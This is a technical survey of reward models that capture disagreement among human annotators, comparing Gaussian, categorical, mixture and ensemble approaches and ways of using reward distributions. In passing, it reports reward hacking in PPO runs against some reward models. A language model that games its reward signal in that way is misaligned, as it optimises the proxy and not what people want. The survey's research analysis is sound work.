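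Yet the differences on PPE-P are small. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, Bradley-Terry scores 59.3%, the plain Gaussian 57.7%, and two of the anchored versions 56.3% and 58.2%. Anchors added up to 10 points over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, but these two versions predict ordinary users' choices less accurately than Bradley-Terry does. At 8 billion parameters on the same data, Bradley-Terry scores 60.4%, the plain Gaussian 60.9% and the anchored versions 60.5% to 61.3%.

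The anchored versions do a little better on other datasets. With 3 billion parameters, they beat Bradley-Terry by 0.5 to 2.1 points on HelpSteer3 and by 1.5 to 2 points on PersonalLLM. If the test uses all 16,038 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so sampling error in the test probably doesn't explain the larger gains. However, repeated training runs could still vary by that much.

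Calibration is arguably a better test than accuracy, since a variance should keep a model from being overconfident on pairs where annotators disagree. On PPE-P, the 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer3 has a Brier score of 0.267. That is worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5, even though the model picks the preferred response 61% of the time. The plain Gaussian is barely better, at 0.264, but the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 0.246. With MultiPref, Bradley-Terry does best at 0.236, followed by the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version at 0.239 and the plain Gaussian at 0.242. Adding a variance therefore doesn't guarantee better probabilities, and even the anchored models are only slightly better than constant guesses.

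### Does the variance help, or does the judge?

The anchored models have a source of information that the others lack. Fang and colleagues also ran the three anchor judges on the benchmarks directly:

| Anchor judge | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Skywork's judge is itself a single-score reward model, built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, it beats the 3-billion-parameter Gaussian model that uses its anchors and trains on MultiPref by 11 points, and the best 8-billion-parameter Gaussian model by more than 4. Good training data evidently matters much more here than whether the reward has a variance.

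When the two responses in a pair fall into different anchor classes, the anchors show which one the judge scored higher. The three classes hold a quarter, a half and a quarter of all responses, so if the two responses fell into them independently, they would land in different classes 62.5% of the time (1 − 0.25² − 0.5² − 0.25²). The true share is likely to be lower, because responses to the same prompt probably get more similar scores than responses picked at random. Even so, many pairs effectively come with a second preference label, from a judge with up to 93% accuracy on RewardBench.

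The gains fit this explanation, since help from a strong judge would matter most to a weak model. With MultiPref and 1 billion parameters, where the plain Gaussian does worse than guessing, Skywork's anchors add 19 points. With HelpSteer2 and 8 billion parameters, the plain Gaussian already scores 88.2%, and the anchors barely change that (87.6% to 88.8%).

However, some results don't fit the idea that the reward model simply copies the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the least accurate judge, scoring 81.7% on RewardBench, but the Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer3 with its anchors scores 83.8%. On MultiPref, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's anchors also gave better results than those of the more accurate DeepSeek-V4-Pro at all three model sizes. These results don't prove that the variance helped, because a network can outperform its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random errors and by combining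 the teacher's labels with human votes.

Fang and colleagues emphasise that their method works with anchors from different sources and still beats nearly all the baselines with half the anchor labels. Both findings are useful to a developer who wants a better reward model at low cost. But all three judges assess general quality, so we would expect similar gains if the network were just learning from them which responses are good.

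A Bradley-Terry model with the same anchors would help to show whether the gain comes from the judge's labels or the learned variance, but none of the reported baselines is such a model. It could use the same two thresholds and treat the probability that a response exceeds threshold τ as σ(r − τ), with no variance to learn. If it improved as much as the Gaussian model, the judge's labels would explain the gain. If it improved less, the difference would be a better estimate of what the variance adds.

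The choice of training data also limits what the benchmarks can show about disagreement. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with a soft label of exactly 0.5, which removed both the pairs that everyone called a tie and the pairs that split people evenly. All of their models trained on the same filtered data, so the filter doesn't obviously favour one of them, but it excludes the most evenly divided votes. In PersonalLLM, the largest of the four datasets, the votes come from ten reward models, which may disagree because of differences in their training data or random errors rather than over anything that divides people.

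### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Reward models are meant to improve other models, so Fang and colleagues also used theirs to select responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and to train that model. They trained the 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref. For best-of-N selection, the language model generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one from sets of up to 64. For PPO, they trained the language model on 20,000 examples and then tested it on 500 held-out prompts. UltraRM, a separate reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored the responses in both experiments.

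The anchored models did best in both tests, and the version with Skywork's anchors led in best-of-N. The plain Gaussian performed much like the two Bradley-Terry models in best-of-N. In PPO, the language models trained against the plain Gaussian and the majority-label Bradley-Terry model soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Adding a variance without anchors therefore seems to have made PPO less stable than it was with the soft-label Bradley-Terry model.

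The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. On a 60:40 pair, soft-label Bradley-Terry training pushes the margin toward 0.41, but a Gaussian model with large variances can fit the same vote with means 1 apart. If PPO uses only the means, it receives a gap about two and a half times as large. Majority labels also inflate margins. This would explain why the three models performed alike in best-of-N, which ignores the size of the gaps, but not in PPO.

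The same penalty weight can therefore be mild for one reward model and severe for another. All the PPO runs used a weight of 0.02, and multiplying every reward by 2.5 has the same effect on the objective as lowering that weight to 0.008. Anchors fix the unit of the rewards, but that unit comes from the judge's scoring scale, which has no particular connection to the Bradley-Terry scale. A fairer test would put all the rewards on a common scale first, or compare the trained language models when they have moved equally far from their starting point. The anchored models might still do better, since they also did better in best-of-N, where scale doesn't matter.

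Fang and colleagues also scored responses by a quantile of the anchored model's distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. In best-of-N, lower quantiles gave better results than higher ones, so it helped to avoid responses with a large standard deviation. They conclude that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable. This could be true even if the standard deviation doesn't measure human disagreement. If it partly measures how hard the anchor judge's scores are to predict, a low quantile would make selection less likely to pick responses whose quality the network can't assess, and that alone would probably raise UltraRM's scores.

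UltraRM is also a single-score model. It may favour some of the same qualities as the anchor judges, which would give the anchored models an advantage that might not appear in human ratings. Its single score can't show whether people disagree about an answer, so it wouldn't show whether a reward model served a minority well. Testing that would require ratings from people whose tastes are known to differ, with separate results for each group.

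## What else can represent disagreement?

A Gaussian reward model can represent how widely opinions of a response vary, but not whether people split into two groups or whether their majority votes form a cycle. Categorical models, mixtures of Gaussians and ensembles can represent at least some of these patterns, though they need more data or computation. Other methods keep a single score and change only the labels or the loss, which can improve the score but doesn't give a separate measure of disagreement.

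### Categorical reward models

A categorical reward model outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels, such as 1 to 5. Let a_i be the probability that response A gets level i, and b_i the same for response B. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, then

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_i a_i · (b_1 + … + b_(i−1) + b_i/2)

When A wins, the pairwise loss is −log of this probability. With a soft label, the loss has one term for each outcome, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

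The three responses below all have an average score of 3. The last three columns show how often people would prefer each one to an opponent that everybody rates 2, 3 or 4:

| Opinions of the response | Against a 2 | Against a 3 | Against a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates it 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| A fifth of people choose each level | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Half rate it 1 and half rate it 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

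A categorical model can represent all three. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the last response would predict 69%, 50% and 31%, which would make the two camps look like an even spread of opinion.

The extra flexibility makes the distribution harder to learn from comparisons. With nine levels, each response has eight free probabilities, so eight responses have 64 unknowns and only 28 win rates to estimate them from. A Gaussian model of the same responses has 14 unknowns. The predictions also depend only on the order of the levels, so relabelling level 5 as level 50 would change the average score without changing any predicted vote.

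Ratings of single responses, such as those in HelpSteer2, supply some of the missing information. On that dataset, Zhang and colleagues' categorical model had an AUROC of 0.648 for finding pairs that people disagree on, compared with 0.582 for their best Gaussian model. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the result suggests that the categorical model is better but doesn't establish it.

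Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a categorical model on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. When they scored responses by a low quantile, the categorical model ranked the harmful response higher in 13.4% of the 187 test pairs, compared with 20.3% for the Gaussian model and 25.1% for the standard one. The improvement over the standard model is nearly three standard errors, but the improvement over the Gaussian is less than two. A categorical model may suit this test because its score distribution for a harmful but informative answer can have two peaks, and a low quantile picks out the lower one.

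Like most Gaussian models, a categorical model draws the two scores independently, so it can predict disagreement on pairs where everyone agrees. Suppose half of people rate a limerick 5 and its misspelled copy 4, while the other half rate them 2 and 1. Everyone prefers the original, but the model predicts that only 75% do, because a quarter of its draws pair one person's 2 for the original with another person's 4 for the copy.

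Independent scores can still produce a majority cycle. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with probability 1/3. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But with independent scores for three responses, these three probabilities can't all exceed about 62%, so the model can't match the 67% in Condorcet's example.

### Reading scores from a language model's digits

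*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies the categorical idea without adding any outputs to the network. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, then takes the next-token probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to add up to one. The loss is −log of the probability that the winner's score is strictly higher than the loser's. To get a single reward, the method averages the nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

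The paper suggests that a wide distribution indicates uncertainty and that several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. The loss complicates this interpretation because it gives no credit for ties. Suppose the model gives two nearly identical responses the same distribution. If all the probability is on level 5, neither response can win, and the loss is infinite. If it is spread evenly over the nine levels, each wins with probability 4/9, and the loss is 0.81. Training therefore widens the distributions of near-identical responses even when nobody disagrees about their quality.

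The loss can also lead the model to predict opposing camps that don't exist. If two distinguishable responses split the vote evenly, the model can reach the lowest possible loss, 0.69, by placing one response half at level 1 and half at level 9, and the other at level 5. It can do this whether people are divided or merely indifferent. Counting ties as half a win would remove both incentives.

The training data can't correct these problems, because each pair in the roughly 130,000 samples has just one winner. The main experiments measure accuracy and calibration, and none compares a response's distribution with how annotators split. Averaging the levels would also hide disagreement between annotators, since a response with scores of 1 and 9 gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 5.

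Another training method, region flooding tuning, uses labels that classify responses as bad, normal or good, corresponding to levels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, much like Fang and colleagues' anchor labels. If the loss only required each score to fall in the right range, training would not favour a score of 9 over 7 for a good winner. The method therefore enlarges the target region so that a wider gap between winner and loser still lowers the loss.

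The 32-billion-parameter OPRM averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, 2.9 points more than GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. In a more controlled test that changed only the loss, the same network scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower with a Bradley-Terry loss. On PPE-P, the OPRM models scored between 61.1% and 65.3%, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek scored 68.3%, though it had a different base model and training data.

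Calibration improved more clearly. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% after region flooding tuning. But this test used quality tiers that GPT-4o and people had checked, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities match how annotators' judgments were divided.

### A mixture of Gaussians

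*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives each response several bell curves instead of one. This reward model is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human feedback discussed earlier. It adds eight "heads" to a frozen language model, and each head predicts a mean μ_k and a standard deviation s_k for every response. The different heads are meant to capture different tastes, and the standard deviations are meant to capture uncertainty.

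Training has two stages. In the first, head k predicts that the winner w beats the loser l with probability

P_k = σ((μ_k(w) − μ_k(l)) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_k(w)² + s_k(l)²)))

and the loss is −log of the average P_k. This lets heads hold opposite opinions. Suppose there are two heads with small standard deviations, and they give the winner probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the second head trained alone, its loss would have a slope of about −0.99 with respect to its margin, a strong push to change its mind. In the mixture, the slope is only about −0.01. A large standard deviation weakens the push further, and a head's standard deviations grow when it predicts the wrong winner.

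However, the loss on a pair depends only on the heads' average prediction. Heads at 0.99 and 0.01 fit a 50:50 vote no better than two heads at 0.5, so the vote can't show whether there are two camps. What each head specialises in must therefore depend partly on the network and its starting values.

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues freeze the heads and train a router, which reads the prompt and any stated criterion and gives head k a weight w_k. The predicted preference is now

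P = Σ_k Σ_j w_k · w_j · Φ((μ_k(w) − μ_j(l)) / √(s_k(w)² + s_j(l)²))

This formula compares one head's score for the winner with every head's score for the loser, so it can underestimate agreement in the same way as the limerick example. It also assumes that the heads share a zero point. The first stage compares responses only within a head, so adding 10 to all of one head's means would not affect that stage, but it could substantially change the second stage's predictions.

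Zhou and colleagues compare their model with a single-score Bradley-Terry model and with MiCRo, another mixture with a router. All use the same 3-billion-parameter base model:

| Test | Bradley-Terry | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, average over five qualities | 76.3% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench | 68.6% | 70.8% | 72.9% |

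RPR is a synthetic dataset in which every pair has two criteria that favour opposite responses. The two mixtures train with the criterion as context and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't, which probably explains most of the 17-point gap. The 1-point lead over MiCRo is a better estimate of what the Gaussian heads add. Both RPR and the HelpSteer2 test simulate disagreement by switching between criteria, so neither shows whether the heads match real groups of annotators.

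The standard deviations averaged 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which was in the training data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the standard deviations measure epistemic uncertainty. But they also grow when labels conflict, so a high value could come from either unfamiliar text or disagreement.

Zhou and colleagues also used the model to train three language models by reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard v2.0, the language models scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 when trained with the full mixture, compared with 2.3, 4.05 and 19.1 with the Bradley-Terry reward. Using only the weighted means of the heads gave 3.05, 6.15 and 19.2, which is 0.4 to 1 point lower than the full mixture.

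The full-mixture reward differs from the others in its variance, but it also measures each response against a fixed baseline response and has an upper limit. Either the baseline or the limit could make reward hacking harder. The published formula also squares the difference from the baseline, so a much worse response would earn as much as a much better one. The training code presumably restores the sign, since the language models improved.

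### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several complete reward functions. Function j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to one. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble predicts that the share of people who prefer A to B is

p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² is at most ε, where p is the true share and the average covers all prompts and pairs of responses.

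Four functions, one for each ranking in the earlier example, would exactly reproduce the votes on the competent, polarising and basic answers if weighted 0.50, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.08. Three equally weighted functions reproduce Condorcet's cycle. This approach can also handle the limerick and its misspelled copy, because the same function scores both responses and every function can score the clean version higher.

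Functions that match the votes don't necessarily correspond to real groups. Halpern and colleagues accept that many different populations can produce the same votes, and aim only for an ensemble that fits. Their definition also ignores how much higher each function scores one response than the other. If two almost identical responses split people 50:50, the ensemble therefore needs functions that disagree about them, just as it would for a limerick and a formal paragraph with the same split.

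#### Why an exact ensemble is hard to find

For one prompt with m responses, an ensemble needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions to match the vote share for every pair exactly, or 29 functions for eight responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that even if a developer knows the exact vote shares, no algorithm can find such an ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Finding an exact ensemble is difficult because no ensemble can produce certain tables of vote shares. A ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so those three shares can't add up to more than 2. With many responses, there are many more such restrictions. An efficient method for finding exact ensembles would also show which tables are possible. That would give an efficient solution to the NP-hard problem of arranging the points of a network in a line so that as few arrows as possible point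 backwards.

An approximate ensemble can be small. Pick k annotators at random and give each one's true reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the number of chosen annotators who prefer A follows a binomial distribution, and the expected squared error of the predicted share is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

The average error over random ensembles of k functions is at most 1/(4k), so at least one ensemble must have an error that small. To reach an error of ε, 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are therefore enough. For an ε of 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, however many prompts and responses there are. The proof doesn't show how to find them, because nobody observes the annotators' full reward functions.

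Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing extreme functions does limited damage. A function counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with random annotators exceeds β times the lowest possible rate, plus (β + 1)√ε. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. This guarantee is weak when people disagree often. In HelpSteer2 the average majority is 74%, so even the best function disagrees with at least 26% of votes. With ε = 0.01, the outlier threshold stays below 100% only if β is less than 2.5, and the limit on the outliers' weight is then above two thirds.

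#### Training the functions one at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in stages. They first train one reward model on the soft labels with a squared-error loss. They then calculate what the ensemble has missed on each pair, e = p − p̂, and train the next model to minimise

(e − σ(r(A) − r(B)))²

After adding each model, they readjust all the weights.

Suppose a pair splits 60:40 in favor of A and the first model prefers A. The ensemble predicts 100% for A, so e is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. If the training data include the pair equally often in both orders, the new model's best prediction is 0.5 + e, or 0.1, so it learns to prefer B. The ensemble then matches the vote if the first model has a weight of 0.6 and the new one 0.4. But if everyone prefers A and the first model is right, e is 0 and the new model's best prediction is 0.5, which favors neither response. If the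 new model ends up preferring B, the ensemble with the same weights will predict only 60% for A, even though the vote was unanimous.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, each with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to bring calibration error below the lowest that any single order could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at about six. They plot the errors but don't list exact values.

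That baseline is easier to beat than it looks. Consider an ensemble of two functions with equal weights that always disagree. It predicts 50:50 for every pair and contains no information about people's preferences. If p is the majority's share, its error is (p − 0.5)², while the best single order has an error of (1 − p)². The single order's error minus the uninformative ensemble's is exactly 0.75 − p, so the average majority in each dataset determines which does better:

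| Dataset | Average majority | Single order's error minus the uninformative ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the single order is therefore weak evidence on the first two datasets but much better evidence on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would be a more informative baseline. Small samples of votes also affect the measured errors. With four votes on a 60:40 pair, even a perfect ensemble has an expected squared error of 0.06.

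The models in an ensemble learned to rank responses differently. Halpern and colleagues had each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and measured the agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For MultiPref, agreement between two models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. Models with no guidance on unanimous pairs would also differ, so this diversity doesn't show that each model represents a coherent point of view.

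### Keeping one score but changing the labels or the loss

Several cheaper methods use information about disagreement to train an ordinary single-score model. Let d be the margin in favour of the recorded winner and p the share of people who prefer that response, and assume that the winner has at least half the vote:

| Method | Loss | Best margin at 50:50 | Best margin at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
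| Soft or ordinal label | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | 0 | 0.41 |
| Margin term | −log σ(d − (2p − 1)) | No limit | No limit |
| Geometric averaging | −log σ((2p − 1) · d) | Any | No limit |

Ordinal labels such as "slightly better" leave the soft-label loss unchanged but contain less random error. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Labels of 0 or 1 that average 0.8 have a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also choose 0.5, they can produce the same average by choosing 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, which reduces the variance to 0.06.

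To test this, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the population's preferences and trained smaller models on labels with different numbers of grades. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
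| Exact simulated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

A second experiment kept the number of comparisons fixed and replaced a quarter of them with ties. The Llama model's cross-entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.33 and the Gemma model's from 6.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than 2 points. Ties evidently made the models less overconfident. Training only on ties failed because the models could fit every label by giving all responses the same score. Both experiments simulate one shared set of preferences, so they show the benefit of cleaner labels but not of representing different groups.

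In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) estimate disagreement when a dataset has only one human label per pair. They ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge each pair ten times, then subtract a number from the margin in the loss. That number is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.6 if they split 8 to 2 and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model therefore has to separate the scores further on pairs with a clear winner.

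A contested pair still gets the ordinary hard-label loss, though, which always falls as the margin grows. The method makes the margins on agreed pairs relatively larger but doesn't push the margins on contested pairs toward zero. Ten samples from one language model may also vary much less than ten people would, or vary for different reasons.

For the test, three annotators estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs whose prompts had one correct answer, it barely changed (0.802 and 0.799). The gain is smaller than the standard error of either correlation, about 0.06, and the annotators' estimates were only three people's guesses about a population. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore provide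 only tentative evidence that the margin helps.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* changes direct preference optimisation by multiplying the language model's implied reward margin by 2p − 1. The multiplier is 0 for a 50:50 pair, which therefore has no effect on training, and 0.2 for a 60:40 pair. When a 60:40 pair's margin is 0, geometric averaging and the ordinary soft-label loss increase it equally strongly in favour of the majority's response. The soft-label loss stops increasing the margin at 0.41, but geometric averaging continues to increase it.

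The paper defends this by arguing that matching vote shares can be a poor way to choose what a model writes. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, one of the two peaks in the training data lay in a low-reward region. The soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting model's most likely action was poor. Geometric averaging put more probability on actions with high rewards. This is a good argument if there is one true reward, as in the simulation. If the 40% want something different, continuing to push the model towards the majority's choice makes it serve them less well.

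None of these three methods outputs a separate measure of spread, so a small margin is as ambiguous as before.

### What each method can express

The last four columns of this table show what each method's output can express if its numbers are correct. Comparisons alone may not determine those numbers.

| Method | Data it needs | Output | Near-ties | Wide spread | Two camps | Majority cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
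| Bradley-Terry with soft or ordinal labels | Comparisons with vote shares or grades | One score | Looks like an even split | No | No | No |
| Margin term | Comparisons and estimated disagreement | One score | No | No | No | No |
| Geometric averaging | Comparisons with soft labels | A trained language model | No | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | Comparisons, plus grades or anchor labels to fix the scale | Mean and variance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
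| Categorical, including OPRM | Comparisons, preferably with ratings | Probability of each level | Yes, if ties earn credit | Yes | Yes | Weak ones |
| Mixture of Gaussians (PRISM) | Comparisons, some with a stated criterion | Several means and variances, with weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak ones |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Comparisons with vote shares | Several scores, with weights | Looks like an even split | Only as differences in rank | Yes | Yes |

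## How should a model use a reward distribution when groups disagree?

A large variance shows that people disagree about a response, but not who disagrees or what the language model should write for them. A developer can have the model avoid divisive responses, present several views, adapt to the user or let the user choose. The mean and variance of each response's reward are enough to avoid divisive responses, but the other options need more information. Every option serves some people better than others.

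### Scoring by a low quantile

The simplest way to use the variance is to score each response by a quantile of its distribution instead of its mean:

score = r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s

Here r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ⁻¹(q) converts the quantile q to a number of standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(q) is 0 for q = 0.5, −0.67 for q = 0.25 and −2.33 for q = 0.01. If the distribution describes people's opinions, a share q of them value the response below this score.

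The competent and polarising answers from earlier sections have the same mean but different standard deviations:

| Quantile | Competent (mean 1, s = 0.5) | Polarising (mean 1, s = 3) | Basic (mean 0, s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.16 | −5.98 | −1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | −1.02 | −0.34 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.34 | 3.02 | 0.34 |

Scoring answers by any quantile below 0.5 ranks the competent answer above the polarising one. Below about 0.34, even the basic answer ranks above the polarising one, although 63% of people prefer the polarising one.

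For safety, a developer often wants to score a response by a low quantile of its reward distribution. If some annotators object to a response because it explains how to hurt somebody, the fact that others like it is a poor reason to write it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the method for such cases, and in their tests it made reward models choose fewer harmful responses. But annotators can also give a response a low score because they find it useless, and they disagree about refusals too, so a low quantile may penalise a cautious refusal as heavily as a dangerous answer.

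For matters of taste, training a language model on a low quantile of the reward distribution usually has an unwelcome effect. If half its readers hate limericks, the model would avoid them and write something that nobody minds. Training on a high quantile would favour the limerick, which might suit a brainstorming tool whose users can discard what they don't like.

Minority needs are the hardest case. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grants and 20% gain 10. We can write those utilities in two ways:

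| | High-income, included | High-income, left out | Low-income, included | Low-income, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the information counts as neutral | −1 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Missing the information counts as a harm | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In the first version, the 10th percentile is −1 if the answer includes the information and 0 if it doesn't, so a model using quantile scoring leaves it out. The result again matches the majority's preference, this time because the majority's mild annoyance counts as a risk and the minority's large benefit doesn't count. In the second version, the 10th percentile is −1 with the information and −10 without it, so the model includes it.

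Every student has the same preference, equally strong, in both versions, so the developer can't use comparisons to work out which version is right. Anchor labels could help, but only if low-income annotators recognised that an answer that didn't mention the grants was missing something.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining people's preferences, and can commit developers to values they never discussed. The technical choice of q is an example, because it determines how many people must dislike a response before their dislike decides its score.

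### Three forms of pluralism

Quantile scoring still ends with one ranking for everybody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could represent several perspectives instead:

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or in one response that combines them. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it.
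- A **steerably pluralistic** model takes a stated attribute, such as a value or a group's perspective, and gives a response that faithfully reflects it.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton response would explain all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would answer from their point of view. A distributional model would argue for broad expansion 50% of the time, for expansion with exemptions 30% of the time and for no change 20% of the time.

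Each form of pluralism has risks. An Overton response can create a false balance by presenting a fringe view alongside a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism reproduces common views even when they are harmful. It also needs a target population, which is hard to choose for a chatbot with users worldwide. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating or studying a population. For advice, where one user asks one question, an Overton response seems more useful than a random draw from public opinion.

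Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model for each reward function in an ensemble. When groups disagree, the system can show the responses from all the models or merge them into one statement. It can also pick the model that best matches a user's stated preference, or sample one in proportion to its weight in the ensemble.

A mean and a variance for each response can't replace the ensemble, because they don't record which opinions go together. Suppose half of all people prefer every limerick to a formal paragraph, and the other half prefer the paragraph. Each reward function in a good ensemble would put five limericks on the same side of the paragraph. If we instead draw a score for each limerick from its own Gaussian, all five land on the same side in only one draw out of 16 on average. The other draws rank some limericks above the paragraph and some below it for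 no reason, so a language model trained on one of them would not learn a consistent point of view.

The ensemble has limits too. Halpern and colleagues train it without annotator identities, so its functions come without labels, and somebody has to work out what each one favours before a user can choose between them. Sampling by weight also needn't match how many people like each response best. The four rankings of the competent, polarising and basic answers given earlier put the basic answer first for 8% of people. Another mixture fits all three pairwise votes exactly but never puts the basic answer first:

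| Ranking | Original share | Alternative share |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising, competent, basic | 50% | 42% |
| Polarising, basic, competent | 0% | 8% |
| Competent, polarising, basic | 13% | 13% |
| Competent, basic, polarising | 29% | 37% |
| Basic, competent, polarising | 8% | 0% |

A system that sampled from the alternative would therefore never give the basic answer, even if 8% of people liked it best.

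Developers can also train a model to present several views, which is one form of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model. *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier system, combined a base model with several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their outputs.

### Training for the worst-off group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit a reward model for each group and then train one language model to serve all of them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

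min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes this objective as the de facto approach to fairness between groups.

When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them with a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. They start with one reward model per group and assign each annotator to the model that gives that person's choices the highest combined probability. They then retrain each model on its own annotators and repeat. If one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, the first model's combined probability is 1.75 times the second's after one choice and about 270 times after ten. The method therefore needs several choices from each annotator and a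 record of who made them. The developer also has to set the number of groups in advance.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested how an ordinary single reward model treats two groups of annotators, both simulated by GPT-4:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

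Most of the damage to the minority happens between 1:1 and 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose out.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter language models and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model, judging by each group's preferences. On three datasets, models trained with the max-min method won 55.6% to 60.0% of comparisons for the second group, while models trained with a single reward from a 10:1 mixture won 45.0% to 46.0%. However, the algorithm that inferred the groups seems to have learned from equal numbers of both, so a single reward trained on a 1:1 mixture would be the fairer comparison. Models trained with that reward won 52.0% to 54.0% for the second group, which is 2 to 8 points below max-min. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

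The objective also compares reward levels between groups, even though those levels have no common zero point. Low-income students' votes can't rule out adding 100 to all their rewards, but they would then never count as the worst-off group. The two versions of the Pell Grant example lead to different policies. If missing the information counts as neutral, max-min training leaves it out, because including it takes the high-income students from 0 to −1. If missing it counts as a harm, the best policy (ignoring the penalty) includes it in 91% of answers, which leaves both groups at about −0.91.

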